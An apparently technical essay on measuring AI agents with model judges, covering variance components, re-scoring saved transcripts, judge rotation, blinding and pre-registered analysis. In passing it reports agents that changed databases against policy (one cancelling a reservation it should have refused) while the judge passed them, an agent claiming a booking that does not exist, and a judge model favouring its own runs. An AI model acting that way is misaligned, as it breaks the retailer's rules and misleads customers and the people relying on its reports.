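# Re-scoring frozen transcripts of AI agents, and sharing the scores without the text

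## Transcripts, AI judges and why a changed score is ambiguous

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using software tools. Many companies that put agents in front of customers use a second language model to score how well they work. Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service agent that handles refunds and late parcels, and every Monday a second model marks the past week's conversations out of 100. If the average falls from 82 one week to 78 the next, the retailer needs to know whether the agent has got worse.

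The agent may have changed. The retailer's engineers may have rewritten its instructions on Wednesday and made it worse. Or the retailer may have changed nothing, while the company that supplies the underlying model changed it without changing its name. Zhang and Esposito (2026) allow for this when they read their own change log in *Reliability of AI Agents*, a study of an agent that conducts live job interviews, because a vendor can update the model it serves under a fixed name. A week with no entries in the log is therefore weak evidence that the agent stayed the same.

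The customers may have changed instead. During a postal strike, for example, more of them are angry about parcels that haven't arrived. The conversations are harder, and an agent as good as last week's gets lower scores.

A score can also change because the judge, the model that assigns it, has changed. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that the judge is itself a model behind someone else's interface, so a silent version update or an edit to the scoring prompt can lower scores while the product stays the same. Someone may also have tightened the rubric, the written list of what the judge has to look for. Human scoring has the same weakness. Zhang and Esposito warn that a firm comparing raw scores over time can mistake a change of reviewer for a decline in the agent.

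Some of the four-point drop may also be luck. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the AI company Anthropic, notes that an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The guide also lists non-determinism as a weakness of model-based scoring, so the same conversation can get 80 on one reading and 75 on another. If the weekly average rests on a few dozen conversations, chance variation in the two models and in which customers wrote in could plausibly explain the whole drop.

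Several of these can happen in the same week, and they can move the score in opposite directions. If an agent improves by three points while the judge becomes seven points harsher, the score also goes from 82 to 78. A steady 82 is just as ambiguous, since the agent could have become worse while the judge became more lenient. Li observes that a team that guesses wrong either rolls back a healthy product or ships a real regression because someone dismissed the alarm as "just the judge".

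### What a transcript holds

Telling these causes apart requires a record of what the agent did, which papers call a transcript, trace or trajectory. Suppose a customer's kettle arrived broken. The transcript typically starts with the agent's standing instructions and the customer's first message. It then records each step in order: the agent calls an identity-checking tool, receives its output, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, refunds a stated amount and writes a closing message. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by staff of the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, adds timestamps, error codes, counts of the text processed and, where the developer has access to it, the reasoning the model wrote out before acting.

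*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of test tasks for customer-service agents in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Its software numbers every event in the transcript and separates what the agent requested from what the surrounding system did by itself. Without this information, a judge could not tell whether the customer agreed to a transaction before or after it went through, or who put it through.

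A transcript records only the interaction. An agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation, which is why Anthropic separates the transcript from the outcome, meaning the state of the world when the run ends. A failure can also be visible only in the transcript. In an example from Yu and colleagues, two agents file the same bank dispute correctly, but one never gives the customer a notice that the regulations require in that case. Anyone who wants to score a run again later should therefore save both the transcript and the outcome.

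### How a judge turns a conversation into a number

A judge (also called a grader, autograder or LLM-as-a-judge) is usually a language model with a prompt that contains instructions, some context about the task, the rubric and the transcript. In Anthropic's sample rubric for an angry customer who wants a refund, the criteria are whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on what the policy lookup had returned.

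The judge in *CXBENCH* goes through a checklist of this kind and reports, for each item, whether the agent passed, how severe any problem is, the number of the relevant event, and the evidence. If the agent fails one item, it fails the judge's whole part of the assessment. Zhang and Esposito use human reviewers, who check groups of items covering matters such as interruptions and audio quality. Each group's score is the share of its items that the agent passed, and the overall index is calculated from the average across groups.

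Suppose the retailer scores conversations in a similar way, using ten equally weighted items. A conversation that passes eight of them gets 80, and the 82 on Monday's dashboard is the average for all of that week's conversations. The same conversation would fail under the stricter *CXBENCH* rule. The score therefore depends on the scoring rule as well as on what the agent did.

It also depends on the rest of the judge configuration: the judge model and its version, the prompt, the rubric, the settings (such as temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices) and the evidence the judge sees. A judge that sees only the agent's closing message cannot penalise a skipped identity check, and a very long transcript may not fit in the judge's input. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, a study of judges that grade computer code, mentions that long inputs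 may lose some of their text.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats swapping the judge model for a newer version as a change of measuring instrument, and separates three things that can change independently. The zero point can shift, so that everything scores a few points lower. The judge can weigh the criteria differently, for example by counting politeness more than accuracy. Or the scale can lose resolution, so that conversations the old version scored differently now all get the same mark. Adding a few points back would correct only the shift in the zero point.

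### Why nobody just checks the answers

None of this would be necessary if there were an answer key. Coding agents often have something close to one, since a program either passes its tests or does not. Test tasks with simulated customers can have one too. *CXBENCH* gives each simulated customer a file of private facts, and ordinary software compares the final business record with those facts. Real customers have no such file. Anthropic says that conversational tasks may have several correct solutions, and that monitoring an agent in service "lacks ground truth for grading".

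People could read the conversations, and Anthropic calls expert judgement the gold standard, but it is slow and expensive. The interviewing agent that Zhang and Esposito studied conducted tens of thousands of interviews a week, and human reviewers scored a small sample. Complaints are free to collect, but few users complain, and those who do tend to have had the worst experiences. The remaining option is a model judge, which can read every conversation but is one more thing that changes.

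### Scoring the same text again, and publishing only the scores

The first remedy is to keep last week's transcripts and score them again with this week's judge. If conversations that averaged 82 last Monday now average 75, the agent did not cause the difference, because the transcripts are the same. Li bases a monitoring method on the fact that only the judge can change the scores of fixed items. A transcript stored unchanged for this purpose is called a frozen transcript.

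Scoring a transcript only once more would leave the result partly to chance, so it makes sense to score each one several times. Statisticians can then divide the spread of the scores into parts with different causes, called variance components.

Re-scoring means grading a saved conversation again, so only the judgement can change. In re-running, the agent does the task afresh and produces a new transcript, which may change both the conversation and the verdict. Yu and colleagues make this distinction in their instructions for reproducing their results. Re-running is hardly possible for an agent in service, because the retailer cannot ask last week's customers to repeat their conversations in the same words.

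Re-scoring requires the original text. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, could not re-examine an earlier experiment with teams of agents because the judge's summaries had been saved but the outputs had been discarded.

The second remedy addresses privacy. Refund conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes family disputes, so the retailer cannot publish them for outsiders to check its measurements, but it may be able to publish the scores. *Can AI interview?* (2026), which compares chat interviews led by an AI with those led by people, does this. Its participants were promised confidentiality, so the transcripts stay private, but its public files contain the scores that two coders independently gave the participants' answers, with interview identifiers and no response text. Anyone can use these files to compute how often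 the coders agreed.

Scoring 200 frozen transcripts five times with each of two judge configurations produces a table of 2,000 rows. Each row needs little more than codes for the transcript and judge configuration, the repetition number and the score. Those columns are enough for every calculation of how consistent the judge is or how far the two configurations differ. Yu and colleagues list recomputing the statistics from saved verdicts, without calling any model again, as a third procedure, separate from re-running and re-scoring. A score-only dataset is such a table released without the conversations. Outsiders cannot use it to check whether the judge misread a particular conversation.

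### A practice with many names

"Frozen-transcript protocol" describes the first remedy adequately, but the name is not settled, and a search for it will miss work that uses other terms. Yu and colleagues use "trace re-grading", Rodrigues uses "re-score", and Li uses both re-scoring and re-judging. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a study of how training changes a model's problem-solving, reports a "judge regrade" of stored answers. OpenAI's *Trace grading* covers any assignment of structured scores to an agent's log, including the first.

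Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, can re-score a saved log with a single command. According to the institute's *Scoring Workflow*, a user can apply a different scorer without repeating the generation step, and Inspect keeps the new scores beside the old ones by default.

Some of the vocabulary is misleading. Fetanat calls the code study a "replay", meaning that it generates new answers, which is re-running. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reruns a judge over fixed pairs of answers, which is re-scoring. "Frozen" can also describe the judge instead of the transcripts. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) is about holding the judge constant while the agent goes through new versions. "Judge drift" has two meanings. Li uses it for a change in the judge. *PromptOps* (2026) also uses it for a judge that has not changed but no longer agrees with what people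 intended, because the cases it judges have changed. Re-scoring old transcripts would not reveal this second kind of drift, because they don't include the new cases. For any of these papers, readers need to find out whether the agent produced new text between one score and the next.

### Consistent and wrong

Suppose a customer insists that the refund window is sixty days, and the agent correctly replies that the customer mentioned sixty days but the policy gives thirty. The judge's instructions are to flag any statement that contradicts the policy. It wrongly flags "sixty days" in the agent's message as a false statement and gives the conversation 40. It gives the same score even if it rereads the transcript a hundred times.

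That judge is perfectly reliable on this conversation because it gives the same score each time the measurement is repeated. Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure, and here it is poor because the agent did what it should have done. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, illustrates the same distinction with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

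Rodrigues raises the same problem with judges of agent teams, whose members quote and dispute one another's claims, so a judge can count an agent's correct report of a teammate's mistake as that agent's own mistake. This kind of error also doesn't cancel out when the retailer compares two versions of its agent. If the new version quotes customers more often before correcting them, its score falls, and every re-scoring will show the same drop, even with a second judge that follows the same instruction just as literally. When Yu and colleagues compare two judge models on the same transcripts, they treat agreement as a measure of consistency, not correctness.

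Reliability is still worth establishing first. If a judge gives the same conversation 40 today and 90 tomorrow, neither score is much use by itself, however good the rubric. But if the judge gives 40 every time, someone has to read the conversation to find out whether that score is wrong, because repeating the scoring won't show it.

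## What repeated scoring of a fixed transcript can and cannot measure

When the same judge scores a frozen transcript again, the text and the judge's tendencies stay the same, so only randomness in its scoring can change the result. To see how much this matters, suppose the retailer writes 50 test tasks with simulated customers. Its agent can attempt each task any number of times, and a model judge scores every transcript out of 10.

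### The parts of a score

A simple statistical model treats each score as a sum:

score = μ + task + run + judge + judge×task + judge×run + repeat

Here μ is the agent's average score over all the tasks and judges the retailer might have used. The task term is how much easier or harder this task is than average, and the run term is how much better or worse the agent did this time than it usually does on this task. The judge term is the judge's overall severity. Severity can also vary with what is being scored, which statisticians call an interaction. A judge may be lenient in general but score refused refunds harshly (judge×task), or mark down one run because the agent wrote a long apology (judge×run). The repeat term is whatever changes when the same judge scores the same transcript again with the same prompt.

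With only one judge, some of these terms can't be separated. The judge's severity adds the same amount to every score, so it looks like part of μ. Its tendency to mark down refused refunds affects every run of that task, so it looks like task difficulty. Its lower score for the long apology looks like the effect of a bad run. Three sources of variation remain, with variances σ²task, σ²run and σ²repeat.

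Now let the agent do T tasks, a times each, and let the judge score every transcript r times. The average of all the scores contains T × a × r separate repeat terms, so their contribution to its variance is σ²repeat/(Tar). All r scorings of a transcript share one run term, so averaging over them does nothing to it. There are only Ta different run terms and T different task terms. Variances of independent terms add up, which gives

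Var(mean) = σ²task/T + σ²run/(Ta) + σ²repeat/(Tar)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of a model's average score into two terms, one for the choice of questions and one for the randomness of the answers.

The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, such as all the requests future customers might make. If the retailer cares only about these 50 tasks, the first term disappears. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions are public, where the goal is for people to know those particular questions. The US standards agency NIST criticizes common analyses of AI tests for relying on unstated assumptions and conflating different notions of performance. A report that doesn't specify the population has both problems.

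The tasks also have to be independent. If twenty of the fifty concern the same postal strike, they contain less information than twenty unrelated ones. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error was three times as large after accounting for questions that shared a passage. Repeats have to be independent too. A system that returns a stored answer when it receives the same input twice would make the judge look perfectly consistent.

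The variances needn't be equal across tasks, because the formula uses their averages, but an average can hide large differences between tasks. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated repeat variances for a set of safety tests and got 0.001 for answers giving specialised advice and 0.033 for answers about sex crimes. The model is also only approximate near the ends of the scale, since a transcript that deserves the maximum score of 10 can't score higher on a generous reading.

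### Fifty tasks and a limited budget

Take σ²task = 4, σ²run = 1 and σ²repeat = 0.5, which are invented figures. With 50 tasks, the three designs come out as follows:

- One run per task, scored once: 0.080 + 0.020 + 0.010 = 0.110
- One run per task, scored ten times: 0.080 + 0.020 + 0.001 = 0.101
- Ten runs per task, each scored once: 0.080 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.083

The last two designs each use 500 scorings. Ten readings of each transcript reduce the variance by 8%, and no number of readings could reduce it below 0.100. Ten runs reduce it by 25%, because each new run also gets a new reading. Neither design reduces the task term. Using the 500 scorings on 500 different tasks would reduce the variance to 0.011 and the standard error (its square root) from 0.33 points to 0.10.

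Running an agent usually costs more than having a model read the result. For a fixed set of tasks, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to score each run about √[(cost of a run ÷ cost of a scoring) × (σ²repeat ÷ σ²run)] times. If a run costs ten times as much as a scoring, and the variance from re-scoring (σ²repeat) is half the variance from re-running (σ²run), that is √5, or about two scorings per run. The ratio of the two variances differs between systems. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance from new responses as from new judgements, while in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) the two sources of spread are similar in size.

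### Two agents on the same tasks

The retailer usually wants to know whether the new version of its agent is better than the old one. If each version gets its own 50 tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is the sum of the two averages' variances, which is 0.220 with one run per task and one score per run. If both versions get the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of the difficulty they share.

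Miller's formula for this case subtracts twice the covariance of the two agents' task averages, divided by the number of tasks. If each task is equally hard for both versions, the task term cancels completely. More realistically, the new version might be better at lost parcels and worse at gift refunds, so the last column below assumes that the two versions share three quarters of the task variance.

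| Design, 50 tasks per agent | Different tasks | Same tasks, difficulty fully shared | Same tasks, three quarters shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, scored once | 0.220 | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| One run, scored ten times | 0.202 | 0.042 | 0.082 |
| Ten runs, each scored once | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.046 |

When difficulty is fully shared, ten runs cut the variance to a tenth. Repeated scoring also helps more, removing 30% of the variance instead of 8%. Advice about how often to repeat is therefore of little use unless it specifies the comparison.

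Wang finds the same pattern in real tests, using question-level results for very many model pairs. When two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to distinguish them. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

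The judge's severity also cancels when one judge scores both agents, provided that it is equally severe with both.

### What freezing the transcripts identifies

Freezing works best for comparing two judge configurations. When last month's judge and this month's judge read the same 50 transcripts, the task and run terms cancel exactly. With one reading each, the difference between the two averages has a repeat variance of 2 × 0.5/50 = 0.020. With ten readings each, the variance is 0.002, which gives a standard error of under 0.05 points. The retailer could detect a change in severity of a fifth of a point this way, but probably could not by comparing two weeks of fresh conversations. If the new judge is harsher only on some kinds of transcript, the retailer needs more transcripts to estimate the average change, because repeated readings only measure the same uneven pattern more precisely.

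A frozen set is less informative about the agent. Suppose the retailer has one transcript per task and scores each ten times. The spread of the ten scores within each transcript gives the repeat variance, 0.5. The 50 transcript averages have a variance of about 5.05, and subtracting the 0.05 of repeat variance that remains after averaging leaves 5. This is σ²task + σ²run, and the two terms can't be separated using these data. They could be 4 + 1, as in the example, or 1 + 4.

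With one run per task, scored once, the variance of the average is 0.110 under either split. Ten runs per task would reduce it to 0.029 if the split is 1 + 4, but only to 0.083 if it is 4 + 1. The retailer can't tell from its frozen set which split it has, so it doesn't know whether to pay for more runs or write more tasks.

Separating task variance from run variance requires the agent to do each task at least twice. For 50 tasks, two runs of each task with two scorings per run, or 200 scorings in all, are enough to estimate task, run and repeat variance separately. Differences between two scorings of one transcript give the repeat variance. Differences between two runs of one task contain run variance plus some repeat noise, and subtracting that noise leaves the run variance. Differences between tasks also contain run and repeat noise, and subtracting both leaves the task variance. If the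 judge scores each transcript only once, run variance can't be separated from repeat variance. Customers won't repeat real conversations, so task variance can't be separated from run variance there.

More readings bring a transcript's average score closer to that judge's long-run average for it, which includes the judge's severity and mistakes. Suppose the retailer's judge is 0.6 points harsher than the judges the retailer might reasonably have chosen. With 50 tasks, each scored once, the usual 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 0.65, and it includes the right figure a little over half the time. With 500 tasks, the interval shrinks to plus or minus 0.21 and almost never includes the right figure. Messing found that intervals that didn't account for the choice of judge and prompt became less trustworthy as the number of items grew, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where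 people vote on which of two model answers is better.

Setting the judge's temperature to zero doesn't solve this. It may make every reading identical, so the measured repeat variance is zero, but Messing points out that the model's underlying uncertainty remains. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature of the model under test. In one of Miller's calculations, a model answers true/false questions with probabilities of being right spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

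### Generalizability theory

Educational testing has long had this problem, since an exam mark depends on the questions and the examiner as well as the candidate. In a 1972 book, Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out a general treatment called generalizability theory, which uses two kinds of study. A G study (for generalizability) has several examiners mark several answers by each candidate, and estimates the variance due to each source. A D study (for decision) uses these variances to predict how precise other designs would be, so the organiser can decide how many questions and examiners to use. Each kind of condition that varies, such as questions or examiners, is called a facet.

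*Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2003) works through an invented writing test. For a single mark, the variance is 0.25 between people, 0.06 between essay questions and 0.02 between raters. Another 0.15 comes from some people doing better on certain questions, 0.04 comes from some doing better with certain raters, and the remainder is 0.12. If everyone answers three questions and two raters mark each answer, the decision (D) study divides each component by the number of conditions it is averaged over.

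The amount of error depends on how the marks are used. If we only want to rank people, we count just the components that can change their order, so the error is 0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09. A severe rater who marks everyone doesn't affect the ranking. If we want to decide who passes a fixed mark, rater severity and question difficulty also count, and the error rises to 0.12. Each use has its own reliability coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 equal to the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the error. The generalizability coefficient, for ranking, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74. The index of dependability, for absolute marks, is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68.

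The coefficients also depend on how broadly the conclusion is meant to apply. If the test will always use these same three questions, then being good at them counts as part of what it measures, and the coefficients rise to 0.88 and 0.86. The marks are the same, but the conclusion now covers only these three questions, and a narrower conclusion is easier to draw reliably.

For AI judges, the transcripts take the place of the candidates, and the facets are the judge models, the wordings of the prompt and the repeats. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows this with simulated data in which three judge models rate 120 emails by language learners, using four wordings of the same instructions and five repeats (which Kishore calls "runs"), for 7,200 ratings in all. Within each combination of model and wording, the five repeats agree very well, with a median reliability of 0.93,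 but the generalizability coefficient of a single rating is only 0.74 once other models and wordings count as equally acceptable.

The gap arises because a judge that overrates a particular email does so in all five repeats, and a calculation based on repeats treats that error as part of the email's quality. Four additional repeats therefore raise the coefficient only to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each give 0.88. These numbers depend on what Kishore put into the simulation, so they illustrate the method and are no guide to actual judges. Kishore also built in a preference for long emails that human raters did not share. Neither the reliability figures nor the agreement with human raters, which looked excellent, revealed this preference. It appeared only when Kishore checked whether the difference between model and human scores grew with email length.

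Another weakness of reliability coefficients is that they depend on which transcripts the judge reads. In the retailer's example, the variance between transcripts is 5 and the repeat variance is 0.5, so the reliability of one reading is 5/5.5, or 0.91. If the same judge reads only routine parcel enquiries, and the variance between those is 0.5, its reliability is 0.50, even though the judge is just as consistent.

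*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates a related problem with a real judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the right verdict on every item was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and returned usable verdicts for 180, and 4.7% of its item verdicts were wrong. Zhu then computed KR-20, a measure of how consistently the items of a test rank the people who take it. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A judge that made no mistakes would have got nearly the same figure, so anyone who took 0.52 to be the judge's reliability would have been misled into thinking it mediocre.

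In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality. Two other borrowed statistics had similar problems. One, a version of the dependability index for pass marks, ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 for error-free verdicts, even though every pass or fail decision based on them was correct. A variance in squared score points is harder to interpret than a coefficient, but it doesn't change merely because the retailer had an easy week, so it makes sense to publish both.

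### CyclicJudge and the choice of judge

For actual judges, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, publish the variance of each component. (Their first author is a different Zhu.) They used five language models both as contestants and as judges. On MT-Bench, a general conversation test marked from 1 to 10, each contestant answered 80 two-part questions ten times. On MindEval, marked from 1 to 5, each conducted 50 simulated mental-health support sessions five times. Every judge scored every transcript once. These are the estimates for two of the contestants:

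| Variance of a single score | GPT-5.2, MT-Bench | Qwen 2.5 7B, MT-Bench | GPT-5.2, MindEval | Qwen 2.5 7B, MindEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 0.634 | 1.530 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Runs | 0.076 | 0.266 | 0.047 | 0.100 |
| Judges | 0.339 | 0.947 | 0.132 | 0.523 |
| Residual | 0.564 | 1.486 | 0.207 | 0.159 |

The judge component on MT-Bench is modest next to the other three, but only those three shrink as the number of tasks grows. For GPT-5.2 with 80 tasks, one run and one judge, they come to 0.634/80 + 0.076/80 + 0.564/80 = 0.016, a standard error of 0.13 points. Adding the judge's 0.339, which isn't divided by 80 because one judge scored every task, raises the standard error to 0.60. An analyst who left out the choice of judge would report less than a quarter of the real uncertainty.

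Each judge scored each transcript only once, so the residual combines repeat noise with consistent differences in how the judges score particular transcripts. It therefore doesn't measure repeat variance alone. MT-Bench's standard settings put the judge at temperature zero, so I expect those differences to account for a good part of the residual.

Having all five judges read everything removes the differences between them, but takes five times as many scorings. CyclicJudge rotates the judges instead. With one scoring per task, it shuffles the 80 tasks and gives the first to judge A, the second to judge B and so on, so that each judge scores 16. Harsh and lenient judges then have equal weight, and their average severities cancel. Without the shuffling, one judge might get a disproportionate share of one kind of task if the tasks were in order of topic.

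With five scorings per task, the method has the agent do the task five times and gives each transcript to a different judge. Leaving aside the task term, which is the same for every plan, Qwen's variance on MT-Bench is then (0.266 + 1.486)/400 = 0.0044. It is 0.0070 if five judges all read a single transcript, and 0.0067 if five transcripts each get a judge at random. This comparison counts only the cost of judging. Five half-hour runs of an agent that uses tools are expensive, so a retailer might well prefer five judges on one transcript. A frozen set allows no new runs, so the method can only rotate judges across the existing transcripts.

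Using a single judge instead of several can change which contestant ranks first. On MT-Bench, with five scorings per task, a single judge drawn at random ranked a different contestant first from the full panel in 51% of trials, while rotating among judges did so in 20%. With fifty scorings per task, rotation disagreed with the panel in 0.2% of trials, while the single judge still disagreed in about half. On MindEval, a single judge disagreed in about 20% of trials, and every method that used several judges agreed with the panel each time.

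Rotation cancels only average severity, and the judges weren't equally severe with every model. The panel ranked Qwen last, but Qwen tied for first on MT-Bench when it was its own judge. Severity also varied between tests. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval, so a retailer can't measure a judge's severity once and apply the same correction to every test. If all five judges favor long answers, the panel's average, which Zhu and colleagues treat as the reference, will favor them too.

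### The objection about wording

Zhu argues in *Three Ways* that repeating a judgement with one fixed prompt measures only the randomness of the model's word choices. Every deployment uses one wording of the instruction, though others would have been just as reasonable, and repeats can't show how much that choice affected the scores. In a small pilot, Zhu had a judge score 20 answers twice and got identical scores, for a reliability of 1.000. A judge that gave the same wrong scores twice would also have a reliability of 1.000.

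Zhu proposes having the same judge score 210 fixed responses with three paraphrases of the instruction, while the checklist stays the same. The variation in scores then divides into a part due to the responses, a part due to the wording, and a remainder. This also works for a judge that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In Zhu's test on simulated data, the calculation recovered a wording variance of 0.177 and an average dependability of 0.87 for such a judge.

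But three wordings are very few for estimating a variance. In 200 simulated studies of that judge, dependability ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 even after leaving out the most extreme tenth. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write. They must all mean the same thing, because a paraphrase that adds a criterion measures something else.

I think the objection is right about what repeats measure, but it matters more for some uses than for others. If the retailer wants to know whether its judge model has changed since last month, it should keep the wording fixed, and any effect the wording has on both versions alike will cancel out. If it wants to tell the public that its agent scores 8.2 out of 10, that figure depends on the wording, and repeating the scoring with the same wording won't show by how much.

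It is less clear how much wording matters in practice. Messing analysed 141 model responses from a safety test with three judge models and five wordings. Differences between the judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the average, and their disagreements over particular items another 16.7%. Wording by itself contributed under 0.5%, but a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected the judges differently. A prompt that makes one judge stricter and another more lenient has little effect on the average of the three, but it fully affects the scores of a retailer that uses only one judge.

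Repeats also contributed less than 0.5%. According to Messing's D study, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each, without repeats, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only a further 5%.

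## How a frozen-transcript study is run

The supplier of the retailer's judge model has released a new version. Before the Monday dashboard switches over, the retailer wants to know how the two versions differ, so it decides to have each version score the same 200 saved conversations five times, for a total of 2,000 scores. Computing the difference takes seconds, and most of the work is making sure that every score comes from those 200 conversations and that neither judge changes during the scoring.

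### Three ways to repeat an evaluation

In *CXBENCH*, Yu and colleagues call re-running "task re-execution", re-scoring "trace re-grading", and recomputing the tables from saved verdicts "statistical reaggregation". The three differ in what they hold fixed:

| Procedure | Held fixed | May change |
|---|---|---|
| Task re-execution | The task and its starting records | The conversation, the final business records and the verdicts |
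| Trace re-grading | The recorded conversation and the final business records | The judge's findings, and whatever the experimenter changes in the judge configuration |
| Statistical reaggregation | The saved verdicts and the statistical method | Nothing |

Only re-grading answers the retailer's question. Re-execution would produce new conversations, so a difference in scores could come from the conversations as well as the judges. Reaggregation would only show whether the retailer had calculated its results correctly.

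Even reaggregating stored verdicts can go wrong. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, replaying them changed four totals by a net one vote each. The analysis also uses random numbers from a fixed seed, so its results are repeatable only if the rows are always in the same order. It now puts the rows in a standard order, regardless of which judge request finishes first.

### Choosing the transcripts

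Drawing conversations at random stops anyone from picking ones that suit a preferred answer. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) used a random draw to compare nine AI models on real scientific requests. They work for K-Dense, which runs an online research agent. They drew 200 user sessions from about 18,000 and kept each user's first message and attached files. They dropped 22 sessions in which at least one model had refused the request, so that every model's average would cover the same tasks. The nine models produced 1,602 runs on the remaining 178 tasks, and three AI judges scored each run once, for a total of 4,806 assessments. Because each judge scored each run only once, the results don't show how much a judge's scores would vary on a repeat, but the safeguards around the judging would suit any re-scoring study.

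A random draw may contain very few of the cases that matter most. If 5% of the retailer's conversations are contested refunds, a sample of 200 will have about ten. The retailer can instead draw 100 contested refunds and 100 other conversations, as long as it weights each group's average by that group's share of all conversations. If the contested refunds average 60 and the others 85, the plain average is 72.5, but the estimate for all conversations is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 85 = 83.75. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses weights in this way. It covers 2,160 runs on tau2-bench, a public test with simulated airline and retail customers, and people checked a weighted sample of 120.

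Failed runs belong in the sample too. In K-Bench, 258 runs broke off early, mostly because the model had reached its input limit. They averaged 2.18 out of 10, compared with 6.73 for the rest. Two low-ranked models broke off in more than half of their runs, so leaving those runs out would have inflated their scores. The judges saw a notice on each run that broke off. Without one, a judge can't tell whether the agent stopped early or the file lost its ending in storage.

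### Storing all the evidence

A judge can only find faults that show in the text it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the correct runs just as often because it was reading the same text. When the same model was told to check each step, it flagged every one of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

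The final state of the retailer's order and payment records matters just as much. In 11 of the 120 runs that people checked for Im, the agent had changed the database when the airline's or shop's policy forbade it. In one, it cancelled a reservation it should have refused to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge read the transcripts, including the tool calls, and passed all 11 runs, but a program that compared the final database with the correct one marked them all as failures.

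If the agent produces files, the judge needs them too. Brueckner and colleagues let their judges open any files each run had left on disk, and the judges opened an average of four per assessment. Nearly half of the runs had left no files, and a judge that read only the final answer could easily have mistaken a description of an analysis for the analysis itself.

Each transcript should also include the name of the agent that produced it. Rodrigues re-scored 1,832 saved outputs from files where the agent's model was left blank. The project's documentation included the models' names, but they were too general to identify an exact version.

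### Fixing the files and hiding their origin

Once the evidence is complete, the retailer computes a cryptographic hash of each file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short code that stays the same unless the file changes, even by a single comma. If the codes match before and after scoring, the files haven't changed. The retailer should keep the list of codes where the people who handle the transcripts can't edit it, because anyone who alters a file can also compute its new code.

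Brueckner and colleagues made the agents' output files read-only during judging and hashed them before and after, which confirmed that the judges had altered nothing. Alteration was a risk because each judge worked as an agent that could write files and run commands, and any change would have affected what the next judge read.

A file's hash depends on how the file is stored as well as on its content. UK AISI's *eval logs*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, describes a command that removes repeated messages from saved logs and compresses them differently. This changes the hash even though the conversation stays the same, so the retailer should convert its logs before hashing them, or hash the extracted text. When re-scoring, it should also avoid the overwrite option, which UK AISI says replaces the original log file.

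The judges should not know which agent they are scoring. In K-Bench, each judge received the task, the agent's final answer, a list of its output files, access to those files and a digest of the transcript. A program had removed model and company names from the text. Directory names were codes made with an HMAC, a hash that needs a secret key. With an ordinary hash, anyone who knew how the codes were made could have identified the models by hashing the nine model names and comparing the results with the directory names. Brueckner and colleagues also withheld the cost per unit of text, because it can reveal the vendor.

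None of this removes writing style. Two of the three judges were also among the agents being scored, and one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored its own runs 0.83 points higher than the other judges' scores would predict, after adjusting for its general strictness. It may have recognised its own style, or it may favour that kind of work. Rodrigues avoided the problem by choosing three judges from companies that had made none of the agents. Those judges also weren't shown earlier labels or told which experimental condition an output came from. The retailer should likewise remove old scores from its files, because a judge shown an earlier score of 82 may repeat it.

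### Writing the plan and running the judges

Before the first judge call, the retailer fixes the judge configuration and writes down its analysis plan. Otherwise it could try several analyses and keep the one it likes. Rodrigues saved such a plan nine seconds before the first judge call in a study of whether AI agents assert more false statements when they can read one another's messages. The plan set out what the paper would claim for each possible result. Rodrigues expected the error rate to rise by 0.07 to 0.08. The measured difference was −0.02, with a confidence interval that included zero, so under the plan's rules the paper had to drop its original claim.

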